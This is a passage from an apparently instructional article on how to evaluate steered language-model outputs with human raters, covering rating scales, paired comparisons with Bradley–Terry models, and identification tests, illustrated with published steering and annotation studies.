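Diallo and colleagues attribute the overlap to the way people perceive emotions, since negative emotions often occur together. The vectors themselves may also contain a mixture of emotions, and these ratings can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could test this by having the same raters score angry texts written by people. If those texts also scored high for disgust, at least part of the overlap would come from anger itself or from how readers perceive it.

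### What the headline figures measure

The study's abstract gives an effect size of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, directly after a statement about steering strength. It is easy to read them as the effect of turning up the strength, but they measure something else. The statistic is partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

$SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in the ratings associated with the effect, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation left over because the effect differs between participants. A value of 0 means no effect, and values near 1 mean the effect is large compared with $SS_{\text{error}}$. The researchers calculated this measure for three effects on each slider.

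| Slider | Target emotion | Steering strength | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Disgust | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Joy | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Sadness | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| Surprise | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.346 | 0.488 | 0.108 |

The 0.616 for disgust is the effect of the target emotion. Averaged over all eight strengths, disgust ratings depended heavily on which vector the researchers had used. The effect of steering strength was 0.291 on disgust ratings and 0.113 on fear ratings.

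Even those two figures average over all six vectors, five of which aren't supposed to produce disgust or fear, so they don't quite show how well steering produces the intended emotion. The last column comes closest, because it measures whether the effect of raising the strength depends on the vector. That column's values are 0.238 for disgust and 0.179 for fear. For comprehensibility, the effect of steering strength is more relevant, since too much of any vector can damage the text, and that effect is 0.488.

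The abstract also calls the effects for disgust and fear the strongest, although the effect for joy is 0.618. Part of that effect comes from the other vectors reducing joy. Ratings of joy rose under the joy vector but fell under the others, to 0.06 in the texts steered most strongly towards disgust.

The abstract's figure for agreement between raters, 0.71 to 0.87, applies to averages of ten raters' scores. The statistic is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. The range excludes surprise, for which even the ten-rater average reached only 0.28.

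| Emotion | One rater | Average of ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Joy | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Fear | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Anger | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Sadness | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Surprise | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Diallo and colleagues treat values from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate reliability, and a single rater's reliability is below 0.5 for every emotion, so researchers who plan to use one rater per text can't cite this study as evidence that such ratings are reliable. The task was also fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers calculated agreement across the eight strengths for one prompt and one target emotion, which range from unsteered to heavily steered text. Raters would probably agree less about texts from two methods that work about equally well.

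The last headline figure is a correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of emotional intensity, though the abstract presents it as agreement about quality. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the human ratings and the classifier scores at each of the eight strengths, then correlated the eight pairs of averages. The 0.776 is the mean of the six emotions' correlations, which range from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust.

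Average human ratings and average classifier scores correlate highly whenever both rise with steering strength. One can check how much the classifier adds by correlating the published average human ratings with steering strength itself, which is known without reading the outputs.

| Emotion | Correlation of average human ratings with the classifier | Correlation of average human ratings with steering strength |
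|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.758 | 0.96 |
| Disgust | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| Fear | 0.973 | 0.97 |
| Joy | 0.813 | 0.80 |
| Sadness | 0.971 | 0.98 |

Steering strength correlates with average human ratings about as well as the classifier's scores do for four emotions, and much better for anger. The classifier's correlation of 0.776 is therefore weak evidence that it can replace human raters. To compare two steering methods, its scores would have to match people's ratings of individual texts, including texts with the same steering strength, and a correlation of averages doesn't test that.

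### Calibrating a relationship-seeking vector

Researchers can also use ratings to choose steering strengths for a later experiment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to AI that behaves like a friend. They trained a vector that makes Llama 3.1 70B more relationship-seeking, meaning that it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had personal experiences and shows interest in the user. Subtracting the vector makes the model cold and formal.

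Before the main experiments, they ran a calibration study to check whether people would notice the difference and whether the vector would make the text incoherent. They recruited 297 UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race. Their three hypotheses were that perceived relationship-seeking would rise linearly with steering strength, that extreme strengths would reduce coherence, and that people's preferences would not follow a linear pattern. They registered these hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the predictions to the results.

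Each participant read three prepared conversations in random order, one with negative steering, one unsteered and one with positive steering. Then they had a live conversation with the model at a steering strength chosen at random from −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Live conversations are closer to real use, but each participant reads different text, so prepared conversations are better for comparing raters.

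After each conversation, participants set sliders from 0 to 100 with opposite words at the ends:

| Quality | Sliders |
|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | Unsociable–sociable, insensitive–sensitive, cold–warm, impersonal–personal, robot-like–human-like, tool–friend |
| Coherence | Incoherent–coherent, confusing–clear, grammatically incorrect–correct |
| Preference | Dislike–like, boring–engaging |

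The researchers averaged the sliders for each quality. They also asked what participants would pay for a month's access, from £0 to £30, but kept this out of the average because it used a different scale. In separate tasks, participants ranked four responses, or four models they were chatting with at once, by how relationship-seeking each was.

Opposites suit this target better than they suit nostalgia, because the vector can push in both directions and coldness is a clear opposite of warmth. Using several sliders per quality also makes the score depend less on how a rater understands a single word, but averaging the sliders can hide differences between them. A model that becomes warmer but no more like a friend could get the same score as one that becomes a little more of both.

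As Kirk and colleagues had predicted, relationship-seeking increased with steering strength in a strong linear trend. Coherence showed no significant linear trend, which they took as a sign that the vector changes the intended behaviour with little damage to the language. They chose strengths from −1 to 1 for the main experiments. Automatic tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities supported this range, with most scores staying within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's. Strengths of −1.5 and 1.5 did more damage.

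The result for coherence provides limited reassurance because a linear trend can't detect the pattern expected under the second hypothesis. If strong steering in either direction damaged the text equally, coherence would be highest in the middle and lower at both ends, and the best straight line through the ratings would be flat. The researchers also fitted curved models and models without the two extreme strengths, which are better suited to finding such damage.

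The main experiments found the kind of curve that the third hypothesis had predicted for preferences. In the larger one, 1,996 people talked to the model every weekday for four weeks, each at one fixed steering strength, and they found it most engaging and likeable at a moderate strength of around 0.5. Ratings also changed with experience. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking models and grown to like the others. A rating study with one short session would have overstated how appealing relationship-seeking models are to regular users.

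### What careful rating cannot remove

People use the same scale differently, even when they read the same text and agree about it. A simple model of a rating is

$$r_{ij} = a_i + b_i\,q_j$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the rating that rater $i$ gives to text $j$, and $q_j$ is how much of the quality the text has. The number $a_i$ describes how generous the rater is, and $b_i$ how far the rater spreads the scores. For two texts, 1 and 2, the difference between one rater's scores is

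$$r_{i1} - r_{i2} = b_i\,(q_1 - q_2)$$

Having every rater judge outputs from every method is useful because differences in the raters' generosity then cancel out. If different people rated method A and method B, one method could win just because its raters were more generous. Kirk and colleagues account for generosity in their analysis by estimating a separate baseline for each participant.

Differences in how widely raters spread their scores don't cancel out. Suppose one rater gives the unsteered kettle answer 1 out of 7 for nostalgia and method B's answer 6, while another gives them 3 and 4. Both see more nostalgia in B's answer, but the average difference of 3 points comes mostly from the first rater. The researcher can rescale each person's ratings to have the same average and spread. This works well only if all raters have read similar texts, and it also removes real differences between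 raters, such as when one truly finds the texts more alike.

This simple model also ignores the ends of the scale. A rater who has given one text a 7 can't score a better one higher, so some people avoid the ends. Because no emotion averaged above 5 even at the highest strength, Diallo and colleagues conclude that their raters generally avoided very high scores. But the averages could also come from raters who disagree strongly, some of whom use the top of the scale freely. At a strength of 0.30, disgust had an average of 4.60 and a standard deviation of 2.64, which is a wide spread on this scale. If half the raters had chosen 7 and half had chosen 2, the average would be 4.5 and the standard deviation 2.5.

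Ratings suffer most when raters interpret the question differently, because they are then judging different qualities. In the emotion study, participants had to select "the intensity of each emotion and the comprehensibility you would assign" to the text. Diallo and colleagues point out that some participants may have judged grammar and awkward repetition, while others may have marked down texts with difficult ideas. Even the unsteered texts averaged only about 5.8 out of 7 for comprehensibility, and it is unclear why participants marked them down.

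The emotion sliders have a similar problem. The quoted wording doesn't clearly separate the emotion the text conveyed, which the researchers wanted to measure, from the emotion it caused in the reader. For example, a calm description of a blocked drain conveys little disgust but may cause a lot.

In the kettle example, method A's "rinse it twice, nostalgic, nostalgic, so nostalgic" is clear about what to do but badly written, so one rater could reasonably give it 6 for comprehensibility and another 2. More raters would make the average steadier, but it would still mix clarity and writing quality in unknown proportions. Asking which of two answers is more comprehensible would avoid differences in how generously raters score and how widely they spread their scores, but these two raters could still choose different answers.

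## Comparing two outputs side by side

In a paired comparison, a rater reads two outputs and says which one shows more of a stated quality. The two raters who used the seven-point scale differently for the kettle answers would both choose method B's answer over the unsteered one.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a theory of pairwise comparisons in 1927, and researchers began using such comparisons early on to evaluate steered text. In 2019 A/B tests of PPLM, a method that steers GPT-2 by changing its activations as it generates text, raters saw two passages and chose the one that better fitted the intended topic or sentiment.

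### One comparison, step by step

The researcher collects two outputs for the same instruction, such as "How do I descale a kettle?" If the instructions differed, an answer about childhood kitchens could beat one about kettles because of the instruction rather than the steering. As with single ratings, the researcher doesn't tell the rater which method produced which output.

A random draw decides which text comes first, because raters may lean towards one position when they can't decide. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts compared Chinese paintings labelled A and B. Every expert chose A more often than B, at rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. They may have had a habit of choosing A, or the better paintings may have had that label more often. A separate random order for each expert makes the second explanation unlikely. Order also affects LLM judges'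 choices.

The rater then answers a question about one quality, such as "Which text is more nostalgic?", with the rubric's definition of that quality next to it. If the question were "Which text is better?", each rater would again have to decide how to weigh usefulness against atmosphere. If the texts seem equal, the rater follows a written rule.

To help find careless raters, researchers can show some pairs again after a long gap, in reversed order, and include pairs of identical texts. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both checks when people rated how similar two responses were. If raters are instead choosing the more nostalgic of two texts, a careful rater should usually choose the same text both times and call identical texts a tie.

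### Steered against unsteered, or method against method

Evaluators can compare a steered output with an unsteered one to see whether steering had an effect, or compare outputs from two steering methods to rank the methods.

Suppose method B and a weaker method, D, each beat the unsteered output in 95 of 100 pairs. D only adds "as my late mother always did" to a plain answer, but that is enough to beat a text with no nostalgia. The equal win rates show that both methods have an effect, but not that B's is much stronger. Comparing B with D directly would show this difference.

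Conversely, B could beat D while both lose to the unsteered output. This could happen if the instruction is about childhood kitchens and the unsteered answer is already nostalgic, but both methods damage it. Researchers can cover both cases by including the unsteered output in the comparisons. With two methods, this takes three comparisons per instruction.

### A model protocol with 320 pairs

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) took three models that generate both text and images and tested whether a steering vector found in one medium also works in the other. An LLM judge compared each steered output with the unsteered output for the same prompt. To check the judge, the researchers had people answer the same kind of question on 320 other pairs.

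The study covers eight concepts, each with two opposite poles, such as happy and sad or clean and dirty. The steering vector can come from text or images, and the output can be text or an image, which gives four combinations. There are ten pairs of outputs for each concept and combination, or 320 pairs in total. Three people independently reviewed each pair and answered A, B or tie.

The researchers randomised the order of the outputs and whether each question was about the trait or its opposite. For a vector that pushes towards happiness, reviewers had to pick the happier output in about half the questions and the sadder one in the rest. They didn't know which output was steered, how strongly, or at which layers of the model.

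Randomising the pole prevents an error that randomising the order can't. Suppose a vector makes the text odd but no happier, and a reviewer always chooses the odder text. If every question asked which text was happier, the reviewer would choose the steered text in 100 of 100 pairs, and the vector would appear to work. If a random half of the questions asked which text was sadder instead, the reviewer's choices would count for the vector in about 50 pairs and against it in about 50, which correctly shows no effect on happiness.

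Hiding the steering strength keeps reviewers from expecting a larger effect from a stronger push. Collecting three reviews per pair keeps one careless answer from deciding the result. The researchers recoded each answer as agreeing with the steering direction, going against it or a tie, and used the majority answer. When all three answers differed, the researchers picked one at random. This favours neither side, but it can count a pair as a success even though no two reviewers agreed. Counting such pairs as ties would avoid this.

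The majority and the LLM judge agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Zeng and colleagues don't report how well the reviewers agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge and how much from the reviewers.

The protocol needs two changes for nostalgia. First, half the questions would ask which text is less nostalgic, because nostalgia has no single clear opposite. Second, the question should include the rubric's condition that the word "nostalgic" gets no credit by itself. Zeng and colleagues told their judge to ignore style, grammar and quality, and said that a text can clearly show an attribute by repeating it. Under that rule, Method A's kettle answer could win because it uses "nostalgic" six times.

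### Counting ties

If raters have to choose, they guess when two texts seem equal. The guesses add noise but favour neither method as long as the texts are shown in random order. Allowing raters to answer "tie" shows how often they saw no difference, but some raters use this option much more often than others. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

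The PPLM tests let raters answer "both" or "neither". This is useful for steering because it separates ties where both methods succeeded from ties where both failed, such as two equally plain answers when the intended style was nostalgic.

The way researchers count ties can change the result. Suppose method X wins 40 of 100 pairs, method Y wins 20, and 40 are ties. X's win rate is 67% without the ties, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 40% if a tie counts as a failure. Zeng and colleagues count ties as failures when they compare steered outputs with unsteered ones. A score of 50% on 100 pairs could then mean 50 correct choices and 50 ties, which is a real effect on some prompts, or 50 correct and 50 wrong choices, which is no effect. Researchers should report wins, losses and ties separately.

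The method used to combine several raters' answers can also change the result. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), four people judged which of two texts expressed more fear about immigration. By majority vote, the first and second texts each won 21 of the 60 pairs, with 13 ties and five invalid results. Under a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability, the first text won 29 pairs and the second won 17, with 14 ties. These pairs were unusually hard because the researchers had picked ones on which a language model's scores disagreed with earlier human comparisons.

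### From win rates to a ranking

With three or more methods, each pair of methods has its own win rate, but researchers usually want one score per method. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, provides such scores. It gives each method $i$ a positive number $s_i$, usually called its strength, which has nothing to do with steering strength. The model assumes that the odds of one method beating another equal the ratio of their strengths:

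$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \frac{s_i}{s_j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that a rater chooses method $i$'s output over method $j$'s. Solving for it gives

$$p_{ij} = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A method with three times another's strength should therefore win three of every four pairs.

The assumption also leads to a prediction that researchers can test. Suppose method X beats method Y in 60 of 100 pairs, and Y beats method Z in 73 of 100. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for X over Y and 73/27 ≈ 2.70 for Y over Z. Since $s_X/s_Z$ is the product of $s_X/s_Y$ and $s_Y/s_Z$, the odds for X over Z should be about 4.06:

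$$p_{XZ} = \frac{4.06}{1 + 4.06} \approx 0.80$$

X should therefore beat Z in about 80 of 100 pairs.

Thurstone's model assumes instead that the impression a text makes on a reader is normally distributed around an average $\mu$, and that the rater chooses the text that makes the stronger impression. This gives $p_{ij} = \Phi(\mu_i - \mu_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\mu$ is measured in standard deviations of the difference between two impressions. Thurstone's model predicts about 81 wins for X, so the two models' predictions barely differ here.

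Now suppose X beats Z in only 50 of 100 pairs. With 100 pairs per comparison, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it would mean that a single number per method can't describe the raters' choices. One possible reason is that raters respond to more than one quality. X might be the most nostalgic and the least readable, Z the reverse, and Y in between on both. Raters might overlook the small differences in readability between X and Y and between Y and Z, but be swayed by the larger one between X and Z.

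A researcher can still fit the model to these results, but the ranking would be misleading. When every pair of methods is compared equally often, the model ranks methods by total wins. Y has 113 wins, X has 110 and Z has 77, so Y comes first even though X beat Y when the two were compared directly. Researchers should therefore publish the win rate for each pair of methods next to the fitted scores.

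Ties need an extension of the model. The version by Davidson, which Zhao and colleagues use, adds a term to the denominator:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j + \nu\sqrt{s_i s_j}}$$

The added term, divided by the same denominator, is the probability of a tie. Ties are most likely when the two methods are equally strong, and $\nu$ describes how readily raters declare a tie.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same material

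In several studies, people judged the same material both one item at a time and by comparison. Zhao and colleagues had experts rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities and then, after a two-day break, compare them in pairs. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators either mark the errors in one translation at a time or choose the better of two.

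In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers either scored legal documents with detailed rubrics or chose the better of two. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the documents from prompts designed to produce three levels of quality, so the researchers could check how well each procedure recovered the intended order of quality.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale for judging how positive 3,207 words and phrases were. In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the one with the most of a quality and the one with the least. With four items, these two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. An item's score is the percentage of times raters picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

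All the measures in the table are 1 for perfect agreement.

| Study | Measure | One at a time | By comparison | Cost of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Agreement between experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.697 | 0.795 | 108 hours instead of 7 |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | Agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.218 | 0.238 | About a third lower |
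| Song and colleagues, English to German | Agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.235 | 0.240 | About a third lower |
| Yang and colleagues | Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 | Less than half the time |
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Rank correlation between two halves of the annotations | 0.95 | 0.98 (best-worst) | 30% of the annotations for equal reliability |

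Comparison did better in every row, but the gain depends heavily on how different the items are. Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality, and a simple choice between two translations improved agreement only slightly. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eight people judge how well captions matched images. Most of its pairs were easy, with quality scores about two points or more apart on a five-point scale. On average, any two people made the same choice in 95% of pairs, while their direct ratings had a correlation of only 0.654. A researcher comparing two good steering methods should expect results closer to those of Song and colleagues.

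Yang and colleagues' 0.908 also makes the individual judgements behind it look more reliable than they were. A single comparison matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. The study had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If each has a 67% chance of being right, the majority of 17 will be right more than nine times in ten. The result also depends on the prompts having produced real differences in quality. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged these differences to be realistic.

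Comparison may help most with abstract qualities. In the study of paintings, agreement improved most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for colour. Nostalgia is probably more like artistic conception than colour, although none of these studies used steered text.

Comparison probably helps because seeing two texts together makes it easier to apply the same standard to both. Song and colleagues found that when the same error appeared in two translations from Chinese, a translator who read them separately marked it in the same place in both only 27% of the time, compared with 67.5% when the translator read them side by side. Agreement was also higher when translators marked errors side by side (0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German) than when they simply chose the better translation. People rating nostalgia might also benefit from underlining the nostalgic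 passages in both texts before choosing.

Comparing outputs side by side can improve agreement between judges more than it improves the validity of their judgements. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used two LLM judges to evaluate advice. When the judges compared texts directly, in both orders, instead of scoring them separately, their agreement with each other rose from 0.746 to 0.877. Their accuracy against the majority of human rankings rose less, from 0.63–0.69 to 0.73.

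### What comparisons cost

In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts took about as long to compare two paintings as to rate one. Individual experts' median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds per pair and from 12 to 46 seconds per painting. The comparisons took 108 hours because each expert had to compare 612 pairs but rate only 50 paintings.

That time might have been better used to collect ratings from more experts. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability grows with the number of raters. By this formula, ratings from about nine experts would be as reliable as comparisons from five, given the study's average correlations between two experts of 0.621 for ratings and 0.739 for comparisons. Collecting those ratings would take about 13 hours at the original speed. The estimate assumes that the additional experts would agree as well as the first five did. It also somewhat overstates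 the advantage of ratings, because the researchers could have used fewer pairs. In a trial with a model's judgements, the ranking stabilised well before 612 pairs.

Best-worst scaling requires fewer judgements than a rating scale but can require more reading. Kiritchenko and Mohammad needed three best-worst judgements per term in each half of the data to match the reliability of ten ratings per term. But each best-worst judgement involves reading four terms, so raters read 12 terms for every 10 they would have read with the rating scale. This hardly matters for single words, but with four long answers about kettles, raters would spend most of their time reading.

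Part of the time saved in Yang and colleagues' study may come from the length of the rubrics, so it may not apply to a single question about nostalgia. The interface can also affect how long judgements take. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared ratings and paired comparisons for videos of computer-generated gestures. Participants could play both videos at once when comparing them but only one at a time when rating them, which may explain some of the difference in speed. Researchers can find out which procedure is faster for their outputs by timing both in a pilot.

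### Weaknesses of comparisons and their remedies

Paired comparisons can rank methods, but they don't measure how much of the intended content or style each one produces. If every strength in the Bradley–Terry model were ten times larger, all the predicted win rates would stay the same, so a method can rank first among several that produce hardly any nostalgia. Including the unsteered output as a competitor gives the ranking a reference point, but it doesn't show how nostalgic the winning method's outputs are.

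Researchers also need some ratings for that. Zhao and colleagues used up to six paintings per category and quality as anchors, choosing ones whose expert ratings agreed closely. The comparisons largely determined the order of the paintings, and the anchors tied that order to the scale from 1 to 5. In the kettle study, a few answers that raters agree should score 0, 1 or 2 could serve as anchors.

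Scores from comparisons are still relative after they are converted to a familiar rating scale. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured the intensity of praise with 718 best-worst judgements, each on four sentences, and converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 7. A score near 7 means only that the sentence is more intense than most of the others in the collection. Someone who read it alone might give it a 5.

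Preferences can also be circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the methods X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

The researcher should check each rater's own choices for circles. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, between 0.10% and 4.47% of all sets of three paintings had inconsistent choices. Random choices without ties would make 25% of the sets circular. If individual raters are this consistent but the majority's choices are circular, the raters probably mean different things by nostalgia, and the researcher should report the groups separately or tighten the definition. If individual raters' choices are often circular, the raters may be guessing or changing their criteria from pair to pair, so the researcher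 needs a narrower question.

The number of comparisons also grows roughly with the square of the number of methods. For $n$ methods, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. With 50 instructions and three raters for each judgement, the totals are:

| Methods | Pairs of methods | Comparisons | Single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 900 | 600 |
| 10 | 45 | 6,750 | 1,500 |

Researchers can leave out many of these pairs as long as the remaining ones connect all the methods. If X and Y were compared only with each other, researchers couldn't tell how they rank against the rest. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, chosen so that any two paintings were either compared directly or both compared with the same third painting. In a test with a model's judgements, the ranking from this number of pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all pairs.

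Researchers don't have to compare a new item with every old one either. In another part of the study, a model compared each new image with only ten images from a reference set of 50, which reduced the number of comparisons from about 4.5 million to about 31,000. A study could likewise compare a new steering method with only a few established ones. The number of pairs a study needs also depends on how small a difference it has to detect.

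The hardest problem to remove is that raters may choose the text they like better. Method B's kettle answer is well written, and a rater may call it more nostalgic just because they enjoy it. Asking half the time which text is less nostalgic helps with raters who always pick their favourite, because their choices then count equally for and against it. It doesn't help with raters who believe the better-written text is more nostalgic, since they will pick the other text as less nostalgic.

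It helps to ask these raters about nostalgia and readability in separate tasks, ideally with different people doing each. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, judgements of different criteria influence each other less when collected in separate tasks, although running several tasks costs more. The researcher can then look at the pairs that readers found equally readable. If method B also wins on nostalgia in those pairs, better writing alone probably doesn't explain its lead.

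## Asking readers to identify the target

An identification test doesn't tell readers the target, unlike single ratings and paired comparisons, which name it in the question. Readers pick the mood of an output from a list, match the output to a reference text, or say which of several texts doesn't belong with the others. The researcher knows what the method was steering towards and can mark each answer right or wrong. Readers who only guess will be right at a known rate.

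### Sixty readers and six moods

Suppose a model steered with method B answers 60 household questions like the one about the kettle, and 60 readers each see one of the answers. They choose the answer's mood from nostalgia, sadness, contentment, amusement, worry and irritation, listed in a different order for each reader. Twenty-seven readers (45%) choose nostalgia, compared with about 17% if they were guessing.

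The 45% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 60 answers. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 33% to 58%. Even the lower end is well above the 17% expected from guessing, so the readers did better than chance. If the test had offered only two options, 45% would have been no better than guessing.

A simple correction puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $c$ the share expected from guessing, the corrected score is

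$$\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

This score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Method B gets (0.45 − 0.167)/(1 − 0.167) ≈ 0.34. If every reader either recognised the mood or guessed evenly among the six, about a third of them recognised it.

Readers who are guessing rarely choose every option equally often. Someone who sees no particular mood in a text about vinegar may choose contentment because it seems the safest answer, and a method for steering towards contentment would then get credit for that guess. Researchers should therefore include unsteered outputs in the same test and use the readers' answers to them as a second baseline.

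### What the wrong answers show

A table of all the answers, right and wrong, shows which moods readers see instead of the target. In this invented example, 60 readers judged each kind of text.

| Text | Nostalgia | Sadness | Contentment | Amusement | Worry | Irritation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method B, steered towards nostalgia | 27 | 19 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Method B, steered towards sadness | 4 | 46 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
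| Unsteered | 4 | 3 | 26 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Only 4 of 60 readers called the unsteered text nostalgic, so steering raised the share from 7% to 45%. Of the 33 readers who missed the nostalgia, 19 chose sadness, but hardly any readers mistook sad text for nostalgic text. Method B's nostalgic text may be too mournful. If so, the developer could build the vector from more affectionate examples. Alternatively, readers may prefer the broader word, "sadness", when both fit.

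Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) published a table of this kind for real outputs in *TEMPER*. They finetuned five versions of Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite maths problems to express one of six emotions without changing the numbers. Crowdworkers then read one problem at a time and chose one of the six emotions or "neutral". Three workers judged each of 140 problems, and the majority answer counted.

| Target | Problems | Correct | Wrong answers |
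|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 | 55% | 3 disgust, 2 fear, 2 joy, 1 neutral, 1 surprise |
| Fear | 17 | 76% | 1 disgust, 1 joy, 1 neutral, 1 sadness |
| Surprise | 9 | 89% | 1 joy |
| Disgust | 18 | 94% | 1 sadness |
| Sadness | 20 | 95% | 1 neutral |
| Joy | 18 | 100% | |
| Neutral | 20 | 100% | |

The overall score was 86.9%, compared with 14% for guessing, but it covers only 122 problems. The researchers left out ten on which the workers reached no majority and eight more while combining the answers. If the ten count as failures, the score falls to 80%. Also dropping the neutral problems, which didn't have to be made emotional, lowers it to about 77%.

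The workers missed nearly half of the angry problems, but all 11 problems they labelled as angry were angry. Single words seem to have misled them. They saw disgust in an angry problem about "stupid makeup", and sadness in a fearful one about a man "trapped" in a pineapple field. Readers in the study by Diallo and colleagues also saw sadness in texts steered towards fear. Unlike separate sliders, a forced choice counts such a text as a failure even if the unintended emotion seems only slightly stronger than the intended one.

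Researchers can also use identification rates to compare methods. Readers identified the emotion in 95.7% of the problems from one of the five versions and 83.3% from another, while an automatic classifier gave all five nearly the same score. However, there were only about 24 problems from each version, so the gap is about three problems.

### Offering the original as an option

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered a model that answers questions about images. Their vectors pushed its answers from the object in the image towards a different target object, for example from a chicken to a pizza. Crowdworkers read a question with the model's answer and picked which of four objects fitted best: the target, the original object and two unrelated ones.

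Including the original object among the answer options separates two kinds of failure. If workers pick it, the steering was too weak to change the subject. If they pick an unrelated object, the output has probably lost its old subject without gaining the new one. In the kettle test, the option "no particular mood" would serve the same purpose.

The workers' choices agreed closely with an LLM judge's scores for how far the steering had worked. The researchers made this comparison to check the judge, and they plotted the relationship without giving an overall accuracy. An overall accuracy would have been a poor measure of how well the vectors worked anyway, because the researchers picked answers from every level of the judge's scale, regardless of how common each level was among the outputs. Some of the questions also named the target, for example by asking whether the image was related to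 it, so a worker could sometimes identify the target just by spotting a repeated word.

### Styles that are hard to put into words

A list of options works only if the target has a name that readers understand in roughly the same way. The manner of one newspaper columnist or the tone of a grandmother's letters may have no such name. A matching test avoids this problem by giving readers a few reference paragraphs in the target style and asking which of several answers about kettles resembles them. The reference paragraphs should be about other subjects, such as trains or gardens, or readers will match the topic. This test could also help with nostalgia, because readers who disagree about what the word means may still agree that two texts share a mood.

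Odd-one-out tests need neither a name for the target nor a chosen reference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used one on features, the directions inside a model that sparse autoencoders find. Researchers usually judge a feature by first describing it in a sentence, but Paulo and Belrose object that people can grasp a feature's meaning intuitively even when they can't sum it up. Acting as the readers themselves, they looked at four short passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, and tried to pick out the one that didn't. They succeeded 65% of the time over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. People new to the task might do worse. For steering, the set could be four answers from method B and one answer in another mood.

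Readers can also judge which of two texts is closer to a third. In *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026), a model played characters based on short descriptions, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict. Psychology students read three characters' answers to the same ten questions, without seeing the descriptions, and said which of two characters behaved more like the third. Three students judged each of 200 triplets. Their answers matched an automatic label 86.1% of the time, even with "cannot tell" counted as disagreement. Agreement was highest (91%) for questions about taking risks and lowest (82%) for questions about personal values, where the same action can have different motives.

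A formula set the right answer here by comparing the characters' choices and the wording of their replies. The 86.1% therefore supports the benchmark's labels but does not directly measure how well a steering method works. The students had to judge what the characters did and ignore how they wrote, so the instructions would have to change for a style such as nostalgia.

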